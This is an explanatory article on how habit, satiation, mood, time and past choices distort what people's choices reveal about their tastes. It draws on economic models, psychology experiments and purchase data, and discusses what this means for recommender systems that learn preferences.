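| Both | 0.29 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

For example, the second unit is worth v(1.5) − v(0.5) = 1.22 − 0.71 = 0.52 with satiation alone, and v(1) − v(0.5) = 0.29 with both satiation and habit.

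Habit and satiation both reduce enjoyment, but satiation lowers demand because the second unit is easy to skip, while habit raises demand because the person would miss that unit. Baucells and Sarin show that willingness to pay depends only on the difference y − r, so equal amounts of habit and satiation cancel. The person in the last row would pay exactly as much as someone with no memory, even though their enjoyment has fallen by 71%, so an observer who saw only what they paid would not detect the change.

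The cancellation doesn't last. If the person takes the second unit, their habit level rises to 0.75 while their satiation stays at 0.5. A third unit then gives only 0.16 of enjoyment, but they would pay 1.99 for it because going without would now feel much worse. A preference learner that measured enjoyment by willingness to pay would infer that the good was getting better with each use.

### Switching and repeating

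Satiation gives people a reason to switch, while habit encourages them to repeat a choice. Baucells and Sarin worked out the best plan for a person who chooses between A and B in each of ten periods and foresees all the effects of each choice. A is twice as good as B when fresh, and only A causes habit or satiation. α is 0.05 when there is habit, and γ is 0.2 when there is satiation.

| What A causes | Best sequence |
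|---|---|
| Habit alone | A A A A A A A A A A |
| Satiation alone | A B A B A B A B A A |
| Both | A B A B A B A A A A |

The last two sequences differ only in the eighth period. Someone who saw only the first seven choices would detect satiation but could not tell that a habit was also forming. With both effects, the person gradually stops looking for variety and settles on A. Baucells and Sarin compare this to someone who alternates between golf and tennis and eventually plays only golf. This could easily look like a lasting change of taste to an observer.

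Repetition doesn't prove habit either. In the same example, suppose the person has both satiation and habit but doesn't plan ahead, and always picks the option they would enjoy more right now. They choose A all ten times, like the planner with habit alone, but their enjoyment of A falls from 0.67 to 0.32. Choosing B in the second period would have given them 0.29 instead of 0.42, but it would have raised their enjoyment of A in the third from 0.39 to 0.54. The two-song listener didn't plan ahead either, but switched because A's value fell below B's, which never happens here.

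People can also repeat or switch choices for reasons that have little to do with satiation or habit. Many people eat the same breakfast every day but want variety at lunch and dinner. *Why do people eat the same breakfast every day?* (2022) attributes this partly to people's goals, with pleasure becoming a stronger reason for eating as the day goes on.

The time between choices helps separate the two effects. Satiation usually fades quickly, while habits take longer to form. Suppose satiation with a good halves every day, and a person's habit level moves 0.3% of the way towards their current consumption each day. After a week without the good, less than 1% of the satiation remains, while the habit level has moved only 2% of the way to its new value. After a year, it has moved about two thirds of the way. Daily records of this person would mostly show satiation, and annual records would mostly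 show habit. But the speeds vary between goods, and Baucells and Sarin suggest that satiation with films and holidays can last a long time.

Small differences in habit can also change how many goods a person uses. Baucells and Sarin consider three equally good goods with γ at 0.2. When α is 0.01 or less, the best plan rotates through all three. At 0.05 it alternates between two and leaves out the third, and at 0.1 or more it sticks to one. Since the goods are identical, the first choice is arbitrary. Two people who started out the same could therefore end up with different hobbies, and a preference learner that observed them only later could mistake this for a difference in their original tastes.

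### Craving and rising consumption

In this model, satiation (y) falls below zero when someone consumes less than they are used to, which Baucells and Sarin interpret as craving. Craving makes consumption more enjoyable, which is why a shower feels better after a long hike. For people with no habit, one unit of consumption gives 1 unit of enjoyment at a satiation level of 0 and v(0) − v(−1) = 2.25 units at a level of −1.

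In one example, a person has 100 units to consume and wants the most intense single experience possible. Saving everything for the last period gives a peak enjoyment of 10. Consuming 26 units five periods before the end and the remaining 74 in the last period gives a peak of 12, because the early consumption creates a habit and the wait creates a craving. But the wait is unpleasant, so total enjoyment across all periods is about 6.4, compared with 10 for saving everything. A service that tried to maximise people's peak enjoyment could therefore leave them worse off overall.

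Deprivation increases desire only up to a point. Someone with no habit would pay 2.45 for a unit when their satiation level was −0.75, but only 1.16 when it was −1.5. Baucells and Sarin compare this to a long fast, after which people may lose interest in food.

Habit also gives people a reason to increase their consumption over time. In the standard model, someone with a fixed budget who doesn't discount the future should spend the same amount every period. With habit, spending early raises the level they compare later consumption with, so they should start low and build up. With satiation alone, the best plan is flat in the middle and higher at both ends, because the first period begins with no satiation and any satiation left after the last does no harm. With both effects, and under mild assumptions about v, consumption rises throughout, except perhaps from the first period to the second.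 In one example, a person with 100 units alternates between two goods while increasing the amount consumed from 3.84 in the first period to 19.3 in the tenth.

A preference learner could easily mistake such a rise for a growing taste for the good. Baucells and Sarin expect the rise to be gentler when the person doesn't know which period will be the last. Other models in which past consumption matters can produce repeated ups and downs. Mitra and Nishimura (2006), in *Intertemporally dependent preferences and optimal dynamic behavior*, describe economies where the best plan fluctuates indefinitely, although a model with consumption independence would predict that it steadily approaches one level.

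### What experiments show about satiation

Psychologists have measured satiation directly by asking people how much they enjoy something as they consume it. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) describes the standard design, in which people taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they choose to stop, and then rate them all again. Their liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others. *Sensory specific satiety* (Wilkinson and Brunstrom, 2016) defines the effect as this relative decline, which distinguishes tiring of one food from being full.

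In one such experiment, reported in *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation*, participants rated two foods about equally pleasant and then ate one of them. Afterwards, the rating of the food they had eaten fell by about 1.9 points more than the other's (95% confidence interval: 0.7 to 3.1). The reward positivity, an electrical brain response to reward, did not reflect this change. So even a direct measurement of a person can miss satiation if it measures the wrong response.

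Satiation can extend to foods that share a flavour, texture, shape or smell with the one eaten. According to Redden, it peaks a couple of minutes after eating and has barely faded an hour later. Digestion is too slow to explain such an early peak. Researchers now group the possible causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's thoughts about what they have consumed.

There is good evidence for the last of these. Redden reports that people with amnesia, who forget what they have just eaten, show less satiation. In one of his own experiments, everyone ate the same assortment of jellybeans, but people who saw labels such as "cherry" tired of them more slowly than people whose labels just said "jellybean". In another, people looked at a beach photo for five minutes and then marked on a scale how often they had seen it. Those whose scale made their exposure look high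 later enjoyed the photo less.

Imagining eating a food can also reduce how much of it people eat. *Exploring the effects of habituation and scent in first-person 360-degree videos* recounts that people who imagined eating an M&M 30 times went on to eat fewer M&Ms than people who imagined eating one. The effect may be fragile. *Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake* describes a test in which 95 students imagined either eating gummy bears or putting coins into a laundry machine, 18 or 36 times, and concludes that imagining food reduces eating only when people have enough self-control available. But if memory and imagination affect satiation at all, a complete log of what someone consumed would not fully determine their satiation level. The updating rule for y also does not account for how a jellybean is labeled.

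Breaks and variety both slow satiation. People enjoyed a massage for longer when it included breaks, although they would have chosen no breaks. Adding variety to a four-course meal increased the amount people ate by more than 40%. That experiment measured eating rather than enjoyment, so factors other than slower satiation may have contributed to the increase. However, switching foods can also restore salivation almost immediately.

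Recovery time varies widely. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation from one week to the next. People who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had hardly recovered three weeks later. A single γ for all goods would therefore be badly wrong, and a single γ for all people would be little better. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* finds that with repetition, enjoyment falls steadily for some people, drops quickly at the start for others, and hardly falls at all for the rest.

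Over longer periods, repetition can make people like something more. In *Can the Palatability of Healthy, Satiety-Promoting Foods Increase with Repeated Exposure*, 42 people on a weight-loss programme rated 28 foods at the start, after three weeks and after six. The programme provided about half of the foods, and ratings of those rose by about 4% relative to the others. The change is small, and participants may have felt they ought to like food that was good for them. Still, eating a food can make it less appealing that night even if eating it repeatedly makes it slightly more appealing over several weeks.

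### Misjudging one's own future wants

If choices are such a poor guide to enjoyment, an obvious alternative is to ask people what they will want. The difficulty is that people answer while in a particular state. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They write this as a weighted average:

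predicted enjoyment = (1 − b) × enjoyment in the future state + b × enjoyment in the current state

When b is 0, the person predicts correctly. When b is 1, they assume that they will always feel as they do now.

In the clearest experiment they describe, researchers asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of those two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

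| When choosing | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

If people predict well when their current state matches their future one, then 78% want the unhealthy snack when hungry and 26% when full, a difference of 52 points. Hungry workers who expected to be full adjusted their choices by 36 points, and full workers who expected to be hungry adjusted theirs by 30, so they anticipated roughly 60% to 70% of the change. These workers had felt hunger every day of their lives, so unfamiliarity is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall.

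People similarly underestimate how much owning something changes its value to a person. In an experiment with coffee mugs, owners wanted $6.37 on average to sell theirs, while buyers would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both groups guessed too close to their own price, even though accurate guesses earned a reward.

The bias also affects predictions about major events. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Another study found that more precise scales made the gap larger, which is evidence against the explanation that patients use the scale differently. Researchers who followed kidney patients over time found that those who received a transplant were less happy a year later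 than they had predicted, and those who did not receive one were happier than they had predicted.

People who act on such predictions can end up with less enjoyment. Baucells and Sarin simulate a hungry shopper who splits a budget of 100 between a food that causes satiation and another good that doesn't. An unbiased shopper spends 25 on the food and gets 18.2 units of enjoyment. One who ignores future satiation entirely spends 50, expects 22.4 units and gets 17.0. A shopping service trained on orders placed before dinner would learn to sell people too much food, and asking them at the time whether they really wanted it wouldn't help.

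Loewenstein and colleagues say that almost all the evidence they know of on mispredicted tastes fits this pattern. They name noise as a possible exception, because people expect to get used to it and often don't. Redden describes other cases that fit less well. People who were about to eat yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less by the end, but came to like it more. Others expected a weekly snack to become much more boring than it did. These people predicted too much change or change in the wrong direction, so a preference learner can't correct forecasts just by assuming people always underestimate change.

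A similar explanation may apply to people who ask for variety in advance and then keep choosing the same thing. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, the published version of Baucells and Sarin's work, shows that people can behave this way because they underestimate how their habits and satiation will change. Their plans and choices would conflict even without random error in either.

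### How strong are habits?

The experiments on satiation last minutes or weeks, which is too short to measure how people get used to a standard of living. Economists have tried to estimate this from spending data, but their results disagree. A common measure is habit intensity, the share of their usual spending that people must exceed before they enjoy what they spend. A value of 0 means there is no habit, and a value of 1 means people enjoy only the spending above their usual level.

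*Survey Evidence on Habit Formation* (Zhou, 2019) lists earlier studies' estimates of how strong habits are. Estimates from national data mostly lie between 0.6 and 0.97. Those from individuals and households range from −0.38 to 0.78, with some near zero; a negative value means the opposite of a habit. Estimates of how fast habits fade range from 9% a year to 99.9% a quarter. The studies use different models, and problems with spending data make it hard to separate habit from stable tastes.

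Zhou tried to avoid these problems by asking people to imagine different spending histories, such as having spent $7,000 a month until now and being about to spend $5,000 a month. Respondents compared "parallel universes" that differed only in past and future spending, and said in which one they would feel better from now on. Prices were the same in every universe, and the survey never mentioned habits. From the answers, Zhou estimates that habits fade by about two thirds a year, and that about 17% of habit comes from other people's past spending rather than one's own.

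His results support the idea that habits exist, but not the usual equations for them. Most models either subtract the habit level from current spending or divide current spending by it, and the answers were inconsistent with both. Baucells and Sarin's model subtracts it, so its general predictions about habit may be more reliable than its exact numbers.

Projection bias could also distort the results of this method. Zhou's respondents had to predict how they would feel after a change in spending, and the dialysis and transplant studies suggest that people underestimate how well they will adapt. If his respondents did the same, the survey understates the strength of habits.

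## How mood, time and situation change choices

Satiation and habit come from a person's past consumption. Wants also change with the time, the person's mood and the situation, which can differ between two people who have consumed the same things. A preference learner can get some of these influences from a clock or a log, but it has to infer the others.

| Influence | Examples | What a system can read | What it must infer |
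|---|---|---|---|
| Regular cycles | Hour, weekday, season | Local time and date | What the person usually does at that time |
| Passing moods | Sadness, irritation, excitement | Only what the person reports | Everything else |
| Situation | Company, task, device, rival options | The device and the options shown | The company and the task |

### Hours and seasons

A sample of about a million Spotify users in 51 countries played 765 million songs to the end in 2016. Spotify scores songs on features such as tempo and loudness, which combine into a rough measure of intensity, from quiet acoustic music to loud dance music. Intensity was highest between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. and lowest around 3 a.m., or an hour later at weekends.

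The same people play different music at different hours. A simple average for each hour could mislead, because different people listen at 3 a.m. and at noon, and users who listened mostly at night had quieter tastes overall. Subtracting each person's average removes this difference, and the daily pattern remains.

For most users, intensity rose by 0.28 points between 4 a.m. and 6 p.m. The gap between teenagers and people over 50 was more than twice as large, at 0.68 points. The seasonal difference was much smaller, with intensity around midsummer only 0.08 points above the rest of the year. The correlation between intensity and day length was 0.029, so day length accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation. With 765 million plays, that correlation is easy to distinguish from chance, but it would barely help a service choose the next song.

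Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust (2021), in *Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference*, found a similar daily pattern, with five blocks from morning to late night, in over two billion Spotify streams. Playlists reflected the pattern more than individual songs did, so the hour may predict the kind of music someone wants better than it predicts a particular song.

These records show what people played, so the pattern can't come from how they answer questions. But the hour may matter only because of what people are doing. *Music we move to*, a study of why people listen to music, describes earlier research in which songs for sleeping were softer, slower and more often instrumental than music in general. If the activity is the cause, a night-shift worker going to sleep at nine in the morning should want quiet music, and a system that relied on the clock would repeatedly mispredict what they want.

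### Moods

Twitter posts are gloomiest in mid-afternoon, yet Spotify users keep playing energetic music then, perhaps to cheer themselves up. This is only a guess, because the posts and the plays came from different people in different years. If people do use music this way, a service that infers a listener's mood must also know whether the listener wants music that matches the mood or changes it.

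*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) lists signals that designers use to infer moods, including changes in browsing time, a sustained rise in skin conductance and long spells of rain. Designers can also ask users directly. The music service Deezer lets users pick one of six moods and builds a matching playlist. Someone who picks a cheerful mood may already be cheerful or may want to be. The selection helps in choosing music either way, but it is closer to a request than to a measurement of mood.

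In the thesis *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2026), people gave higher average ratings to recommendations that took account of their reported mood than to recommendations based on similarity alone. This is good evidence that asking people about their mood helps, but weaker evidence that a system could get the same benefit by guessing it.

Experimenters can get around the measurement problem by inducing moods. In *Emotions of subject and object affect beauty differently for images and music*, participants watched a happy, sad or neutral video. On a five-point scale, the happy video raised their happiness by 0.54 points and the sad one lowered it by 1.18. A follow-up, *Empathy strengthens the effect of emotion on beauty*, found the same imbalance on a ten-point scale, with a rise of 0.58 and a fall of 1.48. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic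 decisions*, which induced moods in 102 people over two sessions, also found it easier to worsen moods than to improve them. So if an experiment finds that happiness has no effect on choices, the participants may not have become much happier.

A sad person who gives a picture a low rating may find it less beautiful or may be rating more harshly. Asking them to choose between two pictures would remove the effect of harsher rating. Letting them take one home would be better still, because it would give them a reason to pick the one they want.

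### Adding context to a recommender

A context-aware recommender can keep the usual lists of numbers for the user and the item, u and i, and add another, c, for the circumstances:

predicted rating = u · i + c · i

The dots are dot products, which combine two lists of numbers into a single number. Suppose the ordinary prediction for a lullaby is 3.5 stars. If c · i is 0.7 at ten at night and −1.2 at nine in the morning, the prediction becomes 4.2 stars at night and 2.3 in the morning. The system learns the numbers in c from past ratings, just as it learns u and i.

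This formula makes the same adjustment for every user. If the hour is to matter more to some people than to others, the system needs separate adjustments for each user, and there is soon too little data to estimate them. With 24 hours, seven weekdays and four kinds of device, there are 672 combinations, and most users will have no ratings in most of them.

*A Study on Enhancing User Engagement by Employing Gamified Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the example of an online shop that promotes sun cream on hot days. The paper also counts age, gender and occupation as context. These stay the same from lunch to dinner, so a "context-aware" system can become more accurate by using them without detecting any temporary change in what people want.

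*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) measured how much each kind of context helped in simulating users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. Without context, the typical error in a predicted rating was 0.489. Adding the time reduced it to 0.472, and adding location, situation and the remaining context reduced it to 0.451, a total improvement of about 8%, nearly half of it from time alone. Context helped much more in simulating when users act, raising a separate timing score from 0.23 to 0.94.

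Even the small gain in rating accuracy is ambiguous, because people may rate a film days after watching it. The recorded time is then when they gave their opinion, not when they formed it. If ratings are higher late at night, people may enjoy films more at night, or they may be more generous when tired. Comparing ratings of films watched at the same hour but rated at different hours would help distinguish these explanations.

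### Sunshine and life satisfaction

In 1983, the psychologists Schwarz and Clore published a telephone survey of 84 people that seemed to show that weather strongly affects how people judge their lives. Among people the interviewers had not prompted to think about the weather, average life satisfaction was 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. Schwarz and Clore suggested that the weather affected people's moods, and that people drew on their moods when judging their lives as a whole.

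Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, looked for the effect in a large Australian survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly. This let them compare each person's answers over time, which matters because people who are free to answer a survey on a sunny day may differ from those who answer in the rain. Active people, for example, tend to be more satisfied than average and busier when the sun is out.

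A day with one standard deviation more sunshine than average raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A change from the worst weather in the data to the best would raise it by only 0.32 points, less than a fifth of the difference in 1983. People in some climates reported more satisfaction than people in others, but this relationship disappeared when Feddersen and colleagues compared each person only with themselves. It probably arose because different kinds of people live in different places.

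Other large studies disagree about whether there is any effect, but none found one nearly as large as the original study did. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, cites an analysis of a million Americans that found no effect, even on days when the sunshine differed from that of recent days. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) reports slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days in a Chinese survey of nearly 30,000 people. Sunshine after the interview did not predict satisfaction, as one would expect if the weather on the day was responsible.

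The link between weather and mood is also weak. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, describes a study of 1,233 Germans in which weather was very weakly associated with bad moods and not associated with good ones. Heat may be an exception. *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites an analysis of more than 1.8 million survey responses in which people reported less joy and more stress and anger above 21°C. A recommender that treats rain as a sign of sadness will usually be wrong, although a heatwave might help it predict mood.

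Feddersen and colleagues argue that the small effect of weather on reported life satisfaction comes from how people answer the question. They think people rely on passing feelings when a question is hard. Weather had almost no effect on satisfaction with nine specific things, such as health, work and free time, and its effect on overall life satisfaction faded as people gained experience with the survey. But sunshine could also make a day better without improving anyone's job or health, so the results for the narrower questions don't prove this explanation.

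A better test is to ask people about something that today's weather can't have changed. *The temperature effect on perceived income* (Sun, Xiang and Jiang, 2024) used a Chinese survey that asked people what they had earned in the previous year. People reported about 580 yuan less on a hot day than on a cold one, when average reported income was about 9,500 yuan. The temperature on the day before or after the interview had no effect. Heat also had no effect on the incomes that the survey's organisers had estimated from other data because a respondent's answer was incomplete. Heat couldn't have changed last year's earnings, so it must have changed how people reported them. Preference learners rarely have a fixed quantity like last year's earnings to check people's answers against.

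### Judges before and after meals

Scheduling can also make choices appear to depend on a person's state. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing.

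This explanation assumes that strong and weak cases were equally likely to come up at any point in a session. Critics who interviewed people involved in the hearings said that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that even a random order could produce the decline if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who made no errors, never got tired and granted 36% of requests. With five minutes left, there was time for 46% of the unfavourable cases but only 12% of the favourable ones. The favourable share of the cases that still fit is therefore

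(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

The approval rate drops from 36% to 13% even though the judge applies the same standard throughout. A case too long to start before the break is heard first afterward, which raises the approval rate at the start of the next session.

The scheduling explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges didn't know the details in advance, though the size of a file might be enough of a clue. When Glöckner removed this foresight from the simulation, a smaller decline of about 15 percentage points remained, partly because he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph. So scheduling could explain much of the pattern, but the simulation doesn't prove that it did. The same problem could arise in annotation if raters put off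 long comparisons until after lunch.

In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) accepted that the order was random and tested the proposed explanation directly. If granting parole is more tiring than refusing it, a judge who has already granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next. The data strongly contradicted this prediction when they assumed that all judges tire in the same way, but the results were more mixed when they allowed each judge to tire differently. A broader theory of fatigue might still fit the data.

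Arkansas traffic courts provide better evidence for fatigue. In *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, Hemrajani and Hobert (2024) found that judges at first hearings dismissed about 30% of charges at the start of a session and under 18% at the end. The order of these hearings was close to random, and they typically last about a minute, so avoiding long cases before a break could have had little effect. The study found no such decline at trial, but only 1,793 charges reached trial, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

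Hunger itself looks like a poor explanation. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) analysed about half a million cases that courts had randomly assigned to judges. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants during Ramadan, and longer daily fasts had a larger effect. *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, in The Vibes, reported that the increase was about 40%, with no such increase among non-Muslim judges. Ramadan also involves prayer and an emphasis on mercy, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of hunger, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hungry judges are generally harsher.

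Even if fatigue leads judges to refuse more requests, it may not change what they think prisoners deserve. On the Israeli boards, written decisions averaged 90 words when the judge granted a request and 47 when the judge refused, so a tired judge may be choosing the decision that takes less writing. In that case, making both decisions equally quick to write should reduce the decline in approvals, whereas it should make little difference if tired judges become less sympathetic.

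## Separating the effects of past choices from stable tastes

People who chose something last time are more likely than others to choose it again. In 1981 the economist James Heckman distinguished three reasons for this. First, people have lasting differences in taste, so coffee lovers order coffee every day. Second, a temporary influence may persist from one choice to the next (a serially correlated shock), such as a cold that makes a person want hot drinks all week. Third, the earlier choice may itself cause the later one (state dependence), as when drinking coffee creates a craving for more.

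The difference matters when someone tries to change what people do. Giving a tea drinker a free coffee makes them more likely to order coffee the next day only if there is state dependence. If a recommender models stable tastes as state dependence, it will overestimate how much its suggestions change what people want. If it models state dependence as stable taste, it will treat preferences that its earlier suggestions produced as strong tastes people already had.

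### How pooling people creates false habits

Suppose Ann orders coffee 90% of the time and Ben orders it 10% of the time. Otherwise they order tea, and their past orders don't affect their next ones. An analyst who combines their records without accounting for their different tastes will find that a person who just ordered coffee is more likely to order it again than a person who just ordered tea is to switch to it. The analyst could mistake this pattern for habit.

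| Whose orders | Chance of coffee after a coffee | Chance of coffee after a tea |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 90% | 90% |
| Ben's | 10% | 10% |
| Both combined | 82% | 18% |

Ann placed nine in ten of the orders that follow a coffee, so the combined chance that the next order is also coffee is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.18 after any other order. One coffee therefore appears to raise the chance of another by 64 percentage points, an effect called spurious state dependence. A café that believed this effect was real would expect Ben to order coffee 82% of the time after a free cup, but his actual chance would still be 10%.

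Estimating a separate taste for each person solves the problem for Ann and Ben. But most people's records are too short for this, so analysts usually assume that tastes follow some distribution across the population and estimate that distribution instead. If they assume a bell curve when the population consists of people like Ann and people like Ben, they will underestimate how much people differ and mistake some of the difference for state dependence.

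Michael Keane, another economist, pointed out the converse, that ignoring true state dependence inflates the estimated differences in taste. Imagine a group of people with identical tastes who flip a coin to choose coffee or tea the first time, then repeat their previous order 90% of the time. About 59% will choose the same drink for all of their first six orders, compared with 3% if they flipped a coin every time. A model without state dependence can fit these choices only if most of the group have strong tastes, half of them for coffee and half for tea.

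The order of a person's choices helps separate the effects of past choices from stable tastes. If their taste is stable and their errors are independent, three coffees followed by three teas is as likely as strict alternation, because only the totals matter. State dependence makes one of these sequences more likely than the other. But a cold that lasts all week also produces long runs. To rule that out, an analyst needs something that changes people's choices for an unrelated reason, such as a sale.

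### Margarine and orange juice

Supermarkets hold sales all the time, which makes their records useful for this purpose. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, studied purchases that the research firm ACNielsen recorded in one American city between 1993 and 1995. They used 429 households that bought tub margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice. In their model, each household values a brand according to

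value = taste for the brand − effect of its price + L (if it was the last brand bought) + random error

When the loyalty bonus L is positive, buying a brand makes a household more likely to buy it again. Each household has its own tastes, price sensitivity and value of L.

Minute Maid accounted for 43% of the orange juice purchases, but households that had just bought it on sale chose it again 74% of the time. As with the café's figures, this difference isn't strong evidence of loyalty, because people who buy Minute Maid on sale probably like it more than average.

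Dubé and colleagues therefore let tastes follow a flexible distribution, built from five overlapping bell curves. Tastes for Shedd's, a margarine brand, had two peaks, one for households that strongly preferred it and one for households that thought it was about as good as other products. A single bell curve would have missed this. They still found evidence of loyalty with the flexible distribution. For orange juice, adding the loyalty bonus raised the logarithm of the data's probability by 94, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Using ten bell curves instead of five did not improve the fit.

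They then shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips and fitted the model again. Shuffling leaves a household's tastes intact but removes any effect of one purchase on the next. On the shuffled data, the model fitted about as badly as one with no loyalty term. If L had only been making up for badly modelled tastes, it would have been just as useful after the shuffle.

The shuffle can't rule out lasting shocks, so Dubé and colleagues also compared loyalty after purchases at full price with loyalty after purchases on sale. A household that bought Minute Maid only because it was cheap should return to its usual brand when the sale ends, unless the purchase itself made it more likely to choose Minute Maid again. If lasting shocks explained loyalty, it should be weaker after a sale, but not necessarily absent, because some sale buyers would have been leaning towards Minute Maid anyway.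 Loyalty was about equally strong in both cases for orange juice and slightly weaker after a sale for margarine.

Two other explanations are that households don't bother to look at other brands, or that they stick with a brand because they know how good it is. If households weren't looking, a prominent display of a rival brand should weaken their loyalty. Displays increased sales of the orange juice they featured but had almost no effect on loyalty. If households were learning, their loyalty should fade as they gained experience, and it didn't. The evidence against learning is weaker, because the brands had been on the market for years and most households probably had little left to learn. The result may not apply to a new song or a new chatbot.

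For the median household, the bonus was worth 21% of the average price of orange juice and 28% of the average price of margarine. For a quarter of households, it was worth at least 75% of the price of margarine.

But we can't conclude that households enjoy a brand more after buying it. Choices depend only on differences in value, so a bonus for staying with a brand and a cost of leaving it can produce the same purchases. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) states the condition for this: the cost of switching to a brand must be the same whichever brand the household is leaving. Which interpretation is right affects what would help households, because they gain from sticking with a brand they have come to like more, but would gain from easier switching if switching is merely a nuisance.

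### What happened before the record began

A record of someone's choices leaves out those made before it began. When ACNielsen started recording purchases, each household had already bought margarine many times, and nobody knew which brand it was loyal to. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) shows that the usual ways of handling this missing history can badly distort the estimate of loyalty.

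One shortcut is to assume that households start with no loyalty. The model then attributes the first purchase entirely to taste, even if loyalty contributed, and so underestimates L. The other is to use the first purchase to set the household's starting loyalty and treat that loyalty as unrelated to its tastes. But households tend to start out loyal to brands they like, so the model attributes repeat purchases to loyalty when they are often due to taste, and overestimates L.

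Simonov and colleagues propose using each household's tastes to infer which brand it was probably loyal to at the start. For any set of tastes and loyalty bonus, the model implies how often a household would be loyal to each brand in the long run, and they draw its initial loyalty from those frequencies. They tested the method on 2,000 simulated households with 30 shopping trips each, then applied it to the same margarine purchases as the earlier study.

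| How the model treats the start | Simulation (true average L = 1) | Margarine purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No loyalty | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| First purchase sets loyalty by accident | 3.04 | 3.10 |
| Corrected for tastes | 1.07 | 1.14 |

These differences are large in practice. If a household would otherwise buy a brand a quarter of the time, one purchase raises the chance of buying it again to 39% with an L of 0.67, 51% with an L of 1.14, and 88% with an L of 3.10. Simonov and colleagues say the bias can be as large as a factor of 2 to 2.5. On the margarine data, the shortcuts gave about 0.6 and 2.7 times the corrected value. The earlier study assumed no loyalty at the start, so it underestimated state dependence.

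Longer records reduce the bias, but slowly. In the 30-trip simulation, 45% of households never changed the brand they were loyal to, so their records contained almost no information about what a change would do. The two shortcuts came close to agreeing, at 0.96 and 1.06, only when each household made 100 purchases, which would take well over a decade. In a second set of margarine purchases by real households, covering 2006 to 2011, the median household made only seven.

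The shortcuts are still useful together. When Simonov and colleagues simulated households with no loyalty, both gave estimates close to zero, so if both give clearly positive estimates, there is probably some real loyalty. However, the true value fell outside the range between the two estimates in a simulation where buying a brand made most households less likely to buy it again, as satiation does. The correction also assumes that the market had settled down before the record began, which is reasonable for margarine but doubtful for people who had just joined a music service.

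### Choices that reveal tastes and choices that change them

All these estimates depend on a formula for how households choose. In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) ask what can be tested without one. In their model, a person always picks what they like best at that moment. Tastes can change over time in any way, as long as past choices don't cause the change. Choices look random only because the analyst can't see the person's current tastes.

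Past choices still help predict later ones in this model. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to do so in 2020, because the earlier vote is evidence of a political preference that usually lasts. Frick and colleagues call this history dependence. They use "consumption dependence" for when consuming something changes what the person wants, which is what Heckman meant by state dependence.

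Even this very general model rules some things out. Suppose 60% of people choose brand x and 40% choose y. A shop offers a similar group a third brand, z, and 15% choose it, all of whom would otherwise have bought y. The people who choose x are the same kind of people in both groups, so they should make the same choices next time. If they don't, seeing z must have affected them, and the model is wrong. But this test can't detect habits, because any effect of buying x on people's tastes would be the same in both groups.

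Turansick (2025), in *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, extends the model to let past choices change tastes, and gives two examples that show how hard this effect is to distinguish from stable tastes. Suppose the people in two populations choose between a raincoat and a T-shirt on two days. In the first population, half choose the raincoat on the first day, and on the second day everyone wants whatever they chose the day before. In the second population, half live where it always rains and prefer raincoats, and half live where it never rains and prefer T-shirts. In both populations, half the people choose the raincoat twice and half choose the T-shirt twice, so observing more people would not distinguish them.

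Changing which options are available would distinguish habit from stable tastes. If only raincoats are available on the first day, everyone in the habit population will want a raincoat on the second, while half of the population with stable tastes will go back to T-shirts.

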